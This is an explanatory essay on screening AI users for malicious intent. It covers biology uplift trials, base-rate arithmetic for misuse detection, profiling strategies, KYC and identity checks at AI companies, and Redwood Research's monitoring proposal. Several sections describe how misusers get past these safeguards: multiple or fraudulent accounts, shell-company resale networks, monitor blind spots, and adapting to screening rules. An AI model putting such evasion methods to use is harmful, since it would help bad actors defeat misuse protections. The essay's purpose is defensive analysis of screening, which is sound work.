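# Screening AI users for malicious intent

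## What does it mean to screen AI users by intent?

Intent screening means using evidence of what a user intends to do to decide whether to serve, restrict or report them. Banks do a form of this when they look for money launderers among their customers, and governments do when they check who will end up with a sensitive export. AI companies adopted the practice later. Many of the capabilities that make their models useful to virologists and network defenders are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a company that sells access to millions of strangers has little idea which purpose any one of them intends.

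### Motive and ability

The interest in users' intentions comes from an argument about why mass killing is rare. Causing harm on a very large scale takes both the desire and the ability, and few people with the desire have had the skill. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that AI will change this. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has inside knowledge and a commercial stake in how governments respond.

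The idea is older than chatbots. In the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put comparable power within reach of small groups, who would need only knowledge. He warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

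Amodei adds that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose, and that such people seldom want to kill strangers. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated. He lists exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum, whose members included a virologist, also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola.

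Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with the claim that ability and malicious intent are negatively correlated. Amodei's answer is that if only capable people can carry out an attack, the attackers on record will be capable, whatever the correlation in the general population. That is plausible, but it also makes the negative correlation hard to check, because people who want to attack but lack the skill leave few traces until attacks become easier.

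Once the skill to commit mass murder is common, only intent separates dangerous people from everyone else. In an invented population of 100 million, one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, and one in ten thousand has the skill. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If everyone had the skill, the number would be 100. If people who want to commit mass murder are less likely than others to have the skill, the first number is even smaller, but the second is still 100.

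Amodei worries about a model that guides an average person through a process lasting weeks or months, not a chatbot that hands over a weapon in one reply. The model would fix mistakes on the way, much as technical support does for someone with a broken computer. He says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that bad actors may not use this help. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of patience, which most disturbed individuals lack. Amodei adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

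He replies that this is "very flimsy protection." Fashions change, some ideological terrorists are very patient (he cites the September 11 hijackers), and even an extremely rare motive needs to occur only once. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over some years and millions of people. There is little data to settle the matter. If the objection is right, the case for screening is weaker, because there is less harm to prevent and the few real offenders are harder to find.

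### Does AI give novices the skill?

The other half of the argument is easier to test, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly in biology, the field that worries Amodei most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, briefly, in using AI. They had a goal for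 each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and an inventory that included things they did not need.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Molecular cloning, in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and virus production remained hard. The models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning, errors that a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they lacked practical skill in sterile technique and in recognizing healthy cells.

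Nine successes in all are weak evidence for a null result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is consistent with no effect or a useful boost, but probably not with a huge one. For comparison, the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold boost.

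A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The co-author also warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in the world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The trial is also biased in the other direction, because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

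Novices do much better on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of these tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates human trials since 2023, lists 57 participants for that trial. The same table includes a randomized exercise from 2024 that found no significant effect and a later trial that found an uplift of about 2.5 times for Claude Opus 4. Averaging these numbers with the laboratory result would be a mistake, because answering a question about an experiment and getting the experiment to work are different skills.

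Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial, from November. Twenty people with no background in science or engineering had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's model Beam and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero on a rubric that outside experts had helped to write, and one scored 56. The trial involved no laboratory work. Every participant used AI, so the trial compares the two models but doesn't measure how much either adds to an internet search. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home without the developer's oversight or any screening.

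In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic assumes that its recent models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical or biological weapons. It calls this assumption conservative and finds it hard to be fully confident either way. In its tests, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. In a defensive exercise about an engineered crop disease, five teams of biologists worked with AI, and graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'.

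So a lack of skill still holds back a complete novice in the lab, but it probably holds back someone with partial training less. Partly trained people are hard to screen, because a biologist with bad intentions asks much the same questions at that stage as one with good intentions. In computer crime, which needs no lab work, attackers' own skill has already stopped predicting how much risk they pose.

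### Limiting the model, the answer or the user

Intent screening aims to keep dangerous help from dangerous people by letting the decision to answer a request depend on the user. Content screening bases that decision only on what the request asks for. A developer can also limit what the model can do, for instance by leaving hazardous material out of its training, but then nobody gets the help, including people who would have used it well.

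Content screening works well for requests that hardly anyone has a good reason to make, such as for complete instructions for a weapon, and for requests that hardly anyone could use to do harm, such as for the life cycle of a frog. It works poorly for requests in between. Suppose someone asks how much of a certain bacterial toxin makes a person ill and how long it stays active in storage. The person could be a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. The vaccines against tetanus and diphtheria consist of inactivated toxin, and anyone developing a vaccine of this kind has to know when the original is still dangerous. A poisoner needs the same information and could ask for it in the same words. A filter that checks only the request must either help both people or refuse both, and a more sophisticated filter would have the same problem, because the text doesn't contain what distinguishes them.

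Companies that screen by content therefore refuse some legitimate work on purpose. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of which biology requests a model should refuse from the general public. In the version that Reflection AI used, 149 of the 398 requests on the refusal list concern legitimate but exploitable research. Other refusals are mistakes. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged a biology question, the system switched to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly for everyday questions about matters such as symptoms and lab results. Most of what the filter had been catching was therefore material that Anthropic was willing to have its best public model answer.

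Screening by intent and screening by content overlap somewhat. If a user writes that he wants to poison his brother, the request contains evidence of his intent, and a content filter may well detect it, but he could leave that statement out.

Anthropic now applies different rules to different users of one underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to R&D World. The general public gets Fable, which passes flagged questions about life-science research to another model, Opus 5. Selected US organizations can get Mythos through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, so a vaccine laboratory in the program can get different help than a member of the public who asks the same question. Giving vetted users capabilities that a company withholds from ordinary accounts is called trusted access.

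### Inferring intent

No company observes intent. It can only infer it, and the evidence comes in three kinds: identity, stated purpose and behavior.

Identity covers who the user is, where they work and what is on record about them. Companies gather this information through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a banking term for verifying who a customer is and assessing the risk they pose, both before and during service. Identity is only weak evidence of intent. Ivins worked in biodefense, so a check of his employer and credentials would have counted in his favor.

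Stated purpose is what users say they are doing, either in an application form or in conversation with the AI. It is more direct evidence of intent than a passport, but it is also the easiest evidence to make up. Its value depends on whether anyone can confirm it, for example by asking the laboratory where the applicant claims to work.

Behavior is what the user does. Usage monitoring, which analyzes activity over many requests, sessions or accounts, can detect signs of misuse that no single request reveals. If Amodei is right that the real danger lies in weeks or months of step-by-step help, a would-be attacker who uses a company's own service will leave a long record of requests. But that record builds up only after the user has started getting help, and a lot of honest research looks alarming to an outsider.

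Even perfect evidence of all three kinds would describe the user only up to the time of the check, and intent can change afterward. Someone who passes honestly in March may have a grievance by September.

Four quantities describe how well a screen works. The base rate is the share of all users who are malicious. Sensitivity is the share of malicious users that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who are malicious. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse, but a screen can have high sensitivity and low precision if it flags nearly all the poisoners but most of the users it flags are vaccine researchers.

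Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure, because a company can review the users it flagged but has no list of the malicious ones it missed. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the screen, so the same screen can be less precise in a population with fewer malicious users. When malicious users are very rare, most of the people flagged can be innocent even if the false-positive rate is low.

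## What can any screen achieve when malicious users are rare?

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented.) The screen flags 900 of the malicious users and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 legitimate users, or about 100,000 people. It flags about 111 legitimate users for every malicious one it catches, so its precision is about 0.9%.

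### The base rate

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once new evidence is in. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The share of flagged users who are malicious equals the share of all users who are both malicious and flagged, divided by the share of all users who are flagged for any reason.

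Before the screen runs, the odds that a given user is malicious are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 900 here. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 111. For half of all flags to be correct, s/f would have to be about 100,000. With a sensitivity of 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of about nine in a million.

Better sensitivity would hardly improve the screen's precision. Catching all 1,000 malicious users would raise it only to 1.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would almost double it, to 1.8%.

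The same screen would do very well against a more common offense. Schneier on Security's *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007) estimated that thieves steal and use about 1% of US credit cards each year. A screen that judged each card once a year, with the same error rates as above, would have a precision of 90%.

One remedy is to check the flagged users again. Suppose a follow-up check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 810 of the 900 malicious users and about 1,000 of the 100,000 legitimate ones, raising precision to about 45%. But the company would then miss 190 malicious users instead of 100.

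This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, but they may well not. If a vaccine researcher's questions about toxins trigger an automated filter, they may also alarm a human reviewer. If the follow-up check flagged half of the innocent people who reached it, instead of 1%, about 50,000 of them would still be flagged and precision would be only 1.6%. A follow-up check is therefore most useful when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a call to the researcher's employer or the user's activity over the following weeks.

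Another remedy is to screen a smaller and riskier pool. Suppose 20,000 people apply for trusted access to a dangerous capability, and 20 of them are malicious. The original screen, with no follow-up, flags 18 of the 20 and about 20 legitimate applicants. Its precision is about 47% because the base rate is 100 times as high as before. Screening applicants does nothing about the other 980 malicious users, who never applied, so it works only if ordinary accounts can't get the capability.

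### Where to set the threshold

Most screens produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more malicious users but also stops more legitimate ones. Let H be the harm prevented by acting on a malicious user and C the harm caused by acting on a legitimate one. If a user is malicious with probability p, acting on average prevents pH of harm and causes (1 − p)C, so acting is worthwhile when p exceeds C/(H + C). If H is 1,000 times C, the company should act on anyone whose probability of being malicious is above about 0.1%.

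That rule applies to the user right at the threshold, not to the average flagged user. A screen can have respectable precision overall even if almost all of its 10,000 lowest-scoring flags are wrong and not worth making.

The right threshold also depends on the response, because C varies with the response. Suppose that pausing a request for human review does 1 unit of harm to a legitimate user, while banning the account and reporting its owner to the police does 1,000. An unstopped malicious user does a million units of harm on average. Pausing prevents 95% of that harm, and banning prevents all of it.

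With 111 innocent people flagged for each malicious one, pausing everyone flagged does 111 units of harm and prevents 950,000. Banning them all does 111,000 units of harm and prevents only 50,000 more than pausing, so the company should pause requests and not ban anyone yet. After the follow-up check, about 1.2 innocent people remain for each malicious one. Banning everyone still flagged then does about 1,200 units of harm to prevent the same extra 50,000, so it is worthwhile by this calculation.

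A mass ban would look worthwhile if the only alternative were to do nothing, since it would do 111,000 units of harm and prevent a million. But almost any response looks better than doing nothing if the imagined harm is large enough. Catastrophic harm can justify acting on very low precision, but it justifies a severe response only if that response prevents enough harm that a mild one would not. The size of the harm is also the least certain number in the calculation, because most people who attempt a catastrophe would probably fail.

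### Whom to check when checks are scarce

Reviewers can check only a limited number of people. William Press proved in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2009) that, in one plausible setting, checking people in proportion to their estimated risk does no better than checking at random.

There are N people, and exactly one is an offender. Person i is the offender with probability pᵢ. Each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, regardless of whom earlier checks picked, as at an airport where nobody records which passengers the guards have already searched. If person i is the offender, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to pick them, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a four. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives

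expected number of checks = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

If the checks are random, every qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If they are proportional to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Checking in proportion to risk finds high-risk offenders sooner, but it repeats so many checks on innocent high-risk people that the gain disappears.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, give a short proof of the best strategy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the qᵢ add up to 1,

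(Σ √pᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ)(Σ qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

Any strategy of this kind therefore needs at least (Σ √pᵢ)² checks on average, and it reaches that minimum only by making each qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist should get three times as many checks.

Suppose one of 100 people is an offender, and ten of them are each nine times as likely to be the offender as each of the other ninety. The offender is then equally likely to be among the ten or the ninety. The table shows the average number of checks it takes to find the offender.

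| How checkers choose | Offender among the ten | Offender among the ninety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Each person once, riskiest first | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

The bottom row drops Press's assumption that checkers have no memory, and its strategy easily beats the square-root rule. Hoogstrate and Klaassen agree with Press that checking people in order of risk is best when checkers can list everyone and control the order. Press called that strategy authoritarian because a government would have to list and sort its citizens. An AI company already has a list of its accounts and can record which ones it has reviewed, so the bottom row fits its situation better than the airport example does.

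Remembering who has been checked helps less if checks often miss offenders, because then even the best strategy has to check people again. Press found that the square-root rule comes closer to the best possible strategy as checks become less reliable. The result also assumes that checks never accuse an innocent person and that the probabilities are correct, which are hard conditions to meet when offenders are so rare.

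Minimizing the average number of checks makes sense if the offender keeps coming back, but a suicide bomber needs only one flight. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, therefore minimizes the chance that the terrorist escapes on a single pass. In an example with 880 passengers and 220 checks, the terrorist escapes 75% of the time if guards check at random, 33.75% if they follow the square-root rule, and 15% if they check the 220 riskiest passengers. As the number of passes grows, though, the strategy that minimizes the chance of escape approaches random checks.

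Some malicious users of an AI system need only one dangerous answer, like a bomber who needs to board only one flight, so reviewers should start with the riskiest requests. Others need help for months and are screened many times, so some random checks make sense in case the risk estimates are wrong.

### People who adapt to the screen

The discussion so far has treated signals as fixed, but people change their behavior when they know what a screen rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school well. If schools start using that number, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops predicting much.

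"Strategic Classification" models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change the signals the rule uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make any change that costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury's score depends on how well its decisions match what Contestant was like before the change.

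Jury can plan for this. Suppose a school wants to admit children whose homes originally had at least 100 books, and admission is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school requires 140 books, a family with 99 won't buy enough to qualify, but a family with 100 will. The school gets the children it wanted, but some deserving families have to buy up to 40 useless books. In AI screening, the equivalent would be paperwork that honest researchers have to complete so that dishonest ones give up.

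The trick depends on the cost function, which describes how hard it is to fake. For a class of cost functions that includes the book example, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules. For cost functions in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule well is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, even finding a rule that small changes can't improve is intractable. Both hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't rule out decent screens in practice.

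For AI companies, how hard each signal is to fake probably matters more than the complexity theory. Anyone can easily change an unverified statement of purpose, so a screen that relies on one will fail however strict it is, whereas a real job at a laboratory takes years to get. Some signals are hard to change because changing them defeats the offender's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware has little reason to send the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers' estimates of how hard the signals were to change were well off. A would-be poisoner likewise can't avoid asking for technical help, but vaccine researchers ask for the same help, so the signal that is hardest to fake can also be a poor guide to intent.

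Keeping the screening rule secret helps for a while, but rules leak, and outsiders can often learn them from the screen's decisions. Because malicious users adapt, a screen's past performance is also a poor guide to its future performance. If adaptation cut sensitivity in the opening example from 90% to 30%, the company would still flag 100,000 innocent people but would catch 300 offenders instead of 900.

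### The debate over data mining for terrorists

After September 11, 2001, US agencies considered searching large databases for patterns that might reveal the next terrorist. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would fail. They opposed searching everyone's records for a statistical profile, but did not object to starting from a known suspect and following the links. Two of the hijackers were suspects before the attack, and the plotters had shared homes, a credit card and a frequent flyer number.

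They argued that a 99% accurate test, applied to 300 million Americans, would flag about three million people, nearly all of them innocent because terrorists are so rare. They also argued that nobody could build such an accurate test. Companies that look for credit card fraud learn from thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks come once every few years and differ from one another. Without a pattern to look for, an agency could only search for unusual behavior, but nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and a terrorist could try to act normally.

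Jonas and Harper's best example is a list that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched for people with traits he thought suggested ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and his list of 1,200 names included five of the hijackers. They point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

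One name in 240 on Asher's list was a hijacker, compared with about one person in 16 million in the whole population. If anyone could have made the list before the attack, it would have been extremely useful for deciding whom to investigate, though far too inaccurate to justify arrests. But Asher made it afterward, so it is very weak evidence of how well such a search can identify attackers in advance.

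In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) argues for treating the results as leads. Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, accepts the base-rate arithmetic and gives an example with a precision of about 1%. But Taipale argues that a real system would work in stages, and only people flagged at one stage would face the more intrusive checks at the next. It is therefore a mistake, in Taipale's view, to imagine a single test whose every positive result leads to something terrible. The important measure is "lift", which is how much more common offenders are among the people selected than in the population at large. Any appreciable lift helps investigators spend their time better.

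Attacks are too rare to provide many examples, but Taipale argues that they depend on more common activities, such as identity theft and buying weapons, which analysts can learn to recognize. Trying to avoid screening can also expose people. When British forces set up a roadblock against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. However, the evidence for screening in stages came mostly from models, and Taipale says that real systems need more research.

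Ranking works for more common offenses. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that if police frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could frisk far fewer people and find almost as many weapons. Researchers can measure this because police find weapons often enough to learn who carries them, but there is no comparable record for terrorists.

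In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council takes a position between the two sides. It calls automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It accepts that data mining can help people decide where to send scarce investigators, but says that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied rights because of a data-mining result alone. It also warns that judging intent is more subjective than judging capability and intrudes more on privacy, because the evidence is often whom people talk to and what they read or search for online.

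The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. Taipale quotes a blog post in which Jonas says that data mining can be "quite useful" for deciding which of too many leads to pursue first. The camps still disagree about whether searching the general population can produce leads worth having.

A company could at least afford to have people review every flagged user in the opening example. If each of the roughly 100,900 reviews took half an hour, the work would occupy about 25 people for a year. Banks employ people to review far more alerts than that. How much reviewers can learn depends on the crime. Fraud and hacking are common enough to give a company confirmed cases, which it can use to find out which signals matter. It has almost no confirmed cases of biological attacks, so it has to rely on experts' guesses about what a plot would look like.

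## What does checking identity establish?

A company can find out who its customers are even if it can't say what a plot would look like. Banks have long done this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and AI companies are now copying parts of the procedure. A hypothetical applicant illustrates how much each part can reveal. She is a microbiologist with a real job, a clean record and a small consulting company, and she has told no one that she plans to poison a former business partner.

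### The steps of a KYC check

The check begins with a form on which a person gives a name, date of birth and address, or a company gives its legal name, address and registration number. The microbiologist fills in everything truthfully, but at this stage the business knows only what an applicant claims. It can still catch some careless fraud, for instance when a hundred applicants give the same address.

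Next, the business or a contractor verifies the claims. It examines a government document for signs of alteration, which can expose a forgery, and compares the portrait with a selfie taken on the spot, which can expose someone using another person's genuine passport. Together, these checks are fairly good evidence that the applicant exists and was present at that moment, but someone else may use the account later.

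The business then compares the name with lists of people and organizations under government sanctions. Many businesses also check whether the person is a politician, who may be taking bribes, and search for news reports linking them to crimes. Common names and names with several spellings cause false matches, so staff have to compare birth dates and other details. A true match with a sanctions list can be enough reason to refuse the customer, because serving someone under sanctions may be a crime. But these lists contain only people who have already come to a government's attention, so the microbiologist wouldn't be on them.

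If the customer is a company, the business also has to find out who really owns it. Suppose company A owns 60% of a consulting firm in Singapore, and company B, in a country the business won't serve, owns all of A. A check of only the firm's direct shareholders will miss B. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* announced a rule in September 2025 that bars any organization, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly.

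Tracing owners works only if the records are honest. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a service that the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. MiniMax ran it through a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax and did not disclose the relationship. The microbiologist, by contrast, owns her company outright and discloses this.

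The business then uses these facts to rate the customer's risk. It may consider the customer's country, line of business and ownership, and the product they want. The rating is based on how similar customers have behaved, or how experts expect them to behave, so two people with the same profile get the same rating.

High-risk customers get a closer look, which banks call enhanced due diligence. A bank may ask where a customer's money came from. An AI company may ask what the user is working on and call the employer, as trusted-access programs do before they release restricted capabilities. This is the first step that checks purpose directly, and it can expose an invented job. The microbiologist could still pass, because her job is real and gives her an ordinary reason to ask about toxins.

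Finally, the business checks again later, either at set intervals or when something changes, such as a company's owners. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, a contract for schools, requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. A later check can reveal a new conviction or sanctions listing, or apply new rules to an existing customer. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user describes passing a review on October 31 and losing the account after a second review on November 12, the day an updated policy took effect.

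Nearly all these steps compare what the applicant presents with an existing record. No record contains the microbiologist's plan, so she passes. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100 million users were malicious. If 50 of those 1,000 had a record that a check could find, a flawless check would stop them and pass the other 950. A user who passed would then be about 95% as likely to be malicious as an unchecked user.

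Catching someone with a false identity is more informative, since few honest people use forged passports. Even then, the person may be trying to get around a regional restriction rather than hurt anyone.

### What AI companies now require

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. Under its current rules, set out in *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and student cards. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

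Most people can use Claude without verifying their identity. Anthropic may ask for verification when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks," or as part of other safety and compliance measures. According to Anthropic's September report, signs that someone is reselling access, or using an account from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, can trigger a check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. In June a spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for potential violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The privacy policy that allows these checks took effect on July 8. It covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity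 verification for Claude use* (2026) explains. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had published no count of checks or closures by November 12.

Identity checks mostly help establish whether someone is eligible for the service. In June, Anthropic listed four reasons it might ban an account after verification: repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms of service, creation of the account from an unsupported location, and use by someone under 18. A passport is good evidence of age but weaker evidence of location, since a citizen of one country may live in another. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that users complained of being banned after verifying with Russian documents. To identify violations of the usage policy or terms of service, Anthropic has to look at what the user did.

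OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began verifying earlier, starting with organizations that use its API, the interface that connects developers' software to its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the original process, from April 2025, which gave organizations that completed it access to advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now calls for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product.

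OpenAI's business verification is closer to what a bank does than its identity verification is. For business verification, OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number and for information about the organization's activities or intended use. It may compare the answers with official records and screen the applicant for compliance risks. Identity verification requires a physical government ID and, if requested, a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organization, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. OpenAI also occasionally asks other users for a government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says there are no exceptions.

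An organization that fails OpenAI's check keeps its existing access but doesn't get the extra models or features. Someone who fails a check that Anthropic began because of suspected abuse loses their account. A blurry photo or an expired passport can cause a failure at either company, so a mistake harms an honest user much more when Anthropic suspects abuse. Anthropic does allow several attempts and an appeal.

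### Making bans stick

Identity checks can be useful without revealing anything about intent. A ban achieves little if the user can open a new account a minute later. If identity checks limit each person to one account, a company that monitors requests has to catch a malicious user only once.

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that companies offer a model's dangerous biological knowledge only through a separate interface that requires a passport. Automated monitors would pick out the most suspicious requests for human experts to audit. If the experts found evidence of a planned attack, the company would ban the user permanently and refer the case to the FBI. Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and the monitors catch each one with a probability of 5%. The chance of catching at least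 one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so even these monitors would be enough to stop almost anyone who had a single identity.

A harder case has 300 risky requests, each with a 1% chance of detection. A user with one identity finishes undetected with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A user who can return under three further identities fails only at the fourth detection. The chance of finishing is therefore the chance of at most three detections in 300 requests:

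Σ C(300, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3

C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 300 requests the company detects. The sum is about 65%. The table gives the chance of finishing for other numbers of identities and for a monitor that is twice as good.

| Identities in all | 1% detection per request | 2% detection per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.7% |
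| 4 | 65% | 15% |
| 6 | 92% | 44% |

The company would have to detect about 2.6% of risky requests, instead of 1%, to hold a user with four identities to a 5% chance of finishing. Making identities scarce therefore helps about as much here as multiplying the monitor's detection rate by two and a half.

The calculation assumes that each detection leads immediately to a ban and has no worse consequence. It also assumes that the user keeps every answer and continues where the last account stopped, which is realistic for advice because a user can save it. If each ban forced the user to start again from the first request, four identities would give only an 18% chance of finishing. Finally, the calculation assumes that the company can't tell that the four accounts belong to one person. If the company can tell, it can ban all four together, and the chance falls back to 5%.

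The assumption that each request has an independent chance of being caught is more doubtful. If the monitor has a blind spot that covers the whole project, the 300th request is no more likely to set it off than the first. The number of requests matters just as much. With 30 instead of 300, a user with one identity would escape detection 74% of the time. Redwood Research thinks that a handful of very good answers probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but concedes that the argument may depend on this. At its own detection rate, about one in 200 people who tried would get through. In case more than 200 people try, it suggests shutting the interface or tightening the monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open.

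Honest users also become more likely to be flagged as they send more requests. If the monitor falsely flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a vaccine researcher who sends 300 of them has a 26% chance of at least one flag. Automatically banning users at their first flag would therefore drive out the researchers who use the model most.

A group can get several identities without false papers. Redwood's scenario involves a small team who aren't top experts, and four members could open four accounts with their own genuine passports. Redwood would consider at least a temporary ban on anyone closely associated with a banned user, which would help if the company knew who the associates were. A real name also lets the police investigate. Someone acting alone under their own name could get a visit from the FBI after the first detection, and further identities would then be of little use.

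### How scarce are identities?

The best public evidence comes from companies that wanted to copy Claude. Distillation is training one AI model on another's answers, which is ordinary when a developer uses its own models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and forbids outsiders to distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

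That is about 670 exchanges per account, more than twice the 300 requests in the example above. The comparison is loose, because many distillation requests look harmless individually, whereas questions about weapons are more likely to trigger a filter. But it suggests that a fraudulent account could last long enough to be useful, and that losing one mattered little.

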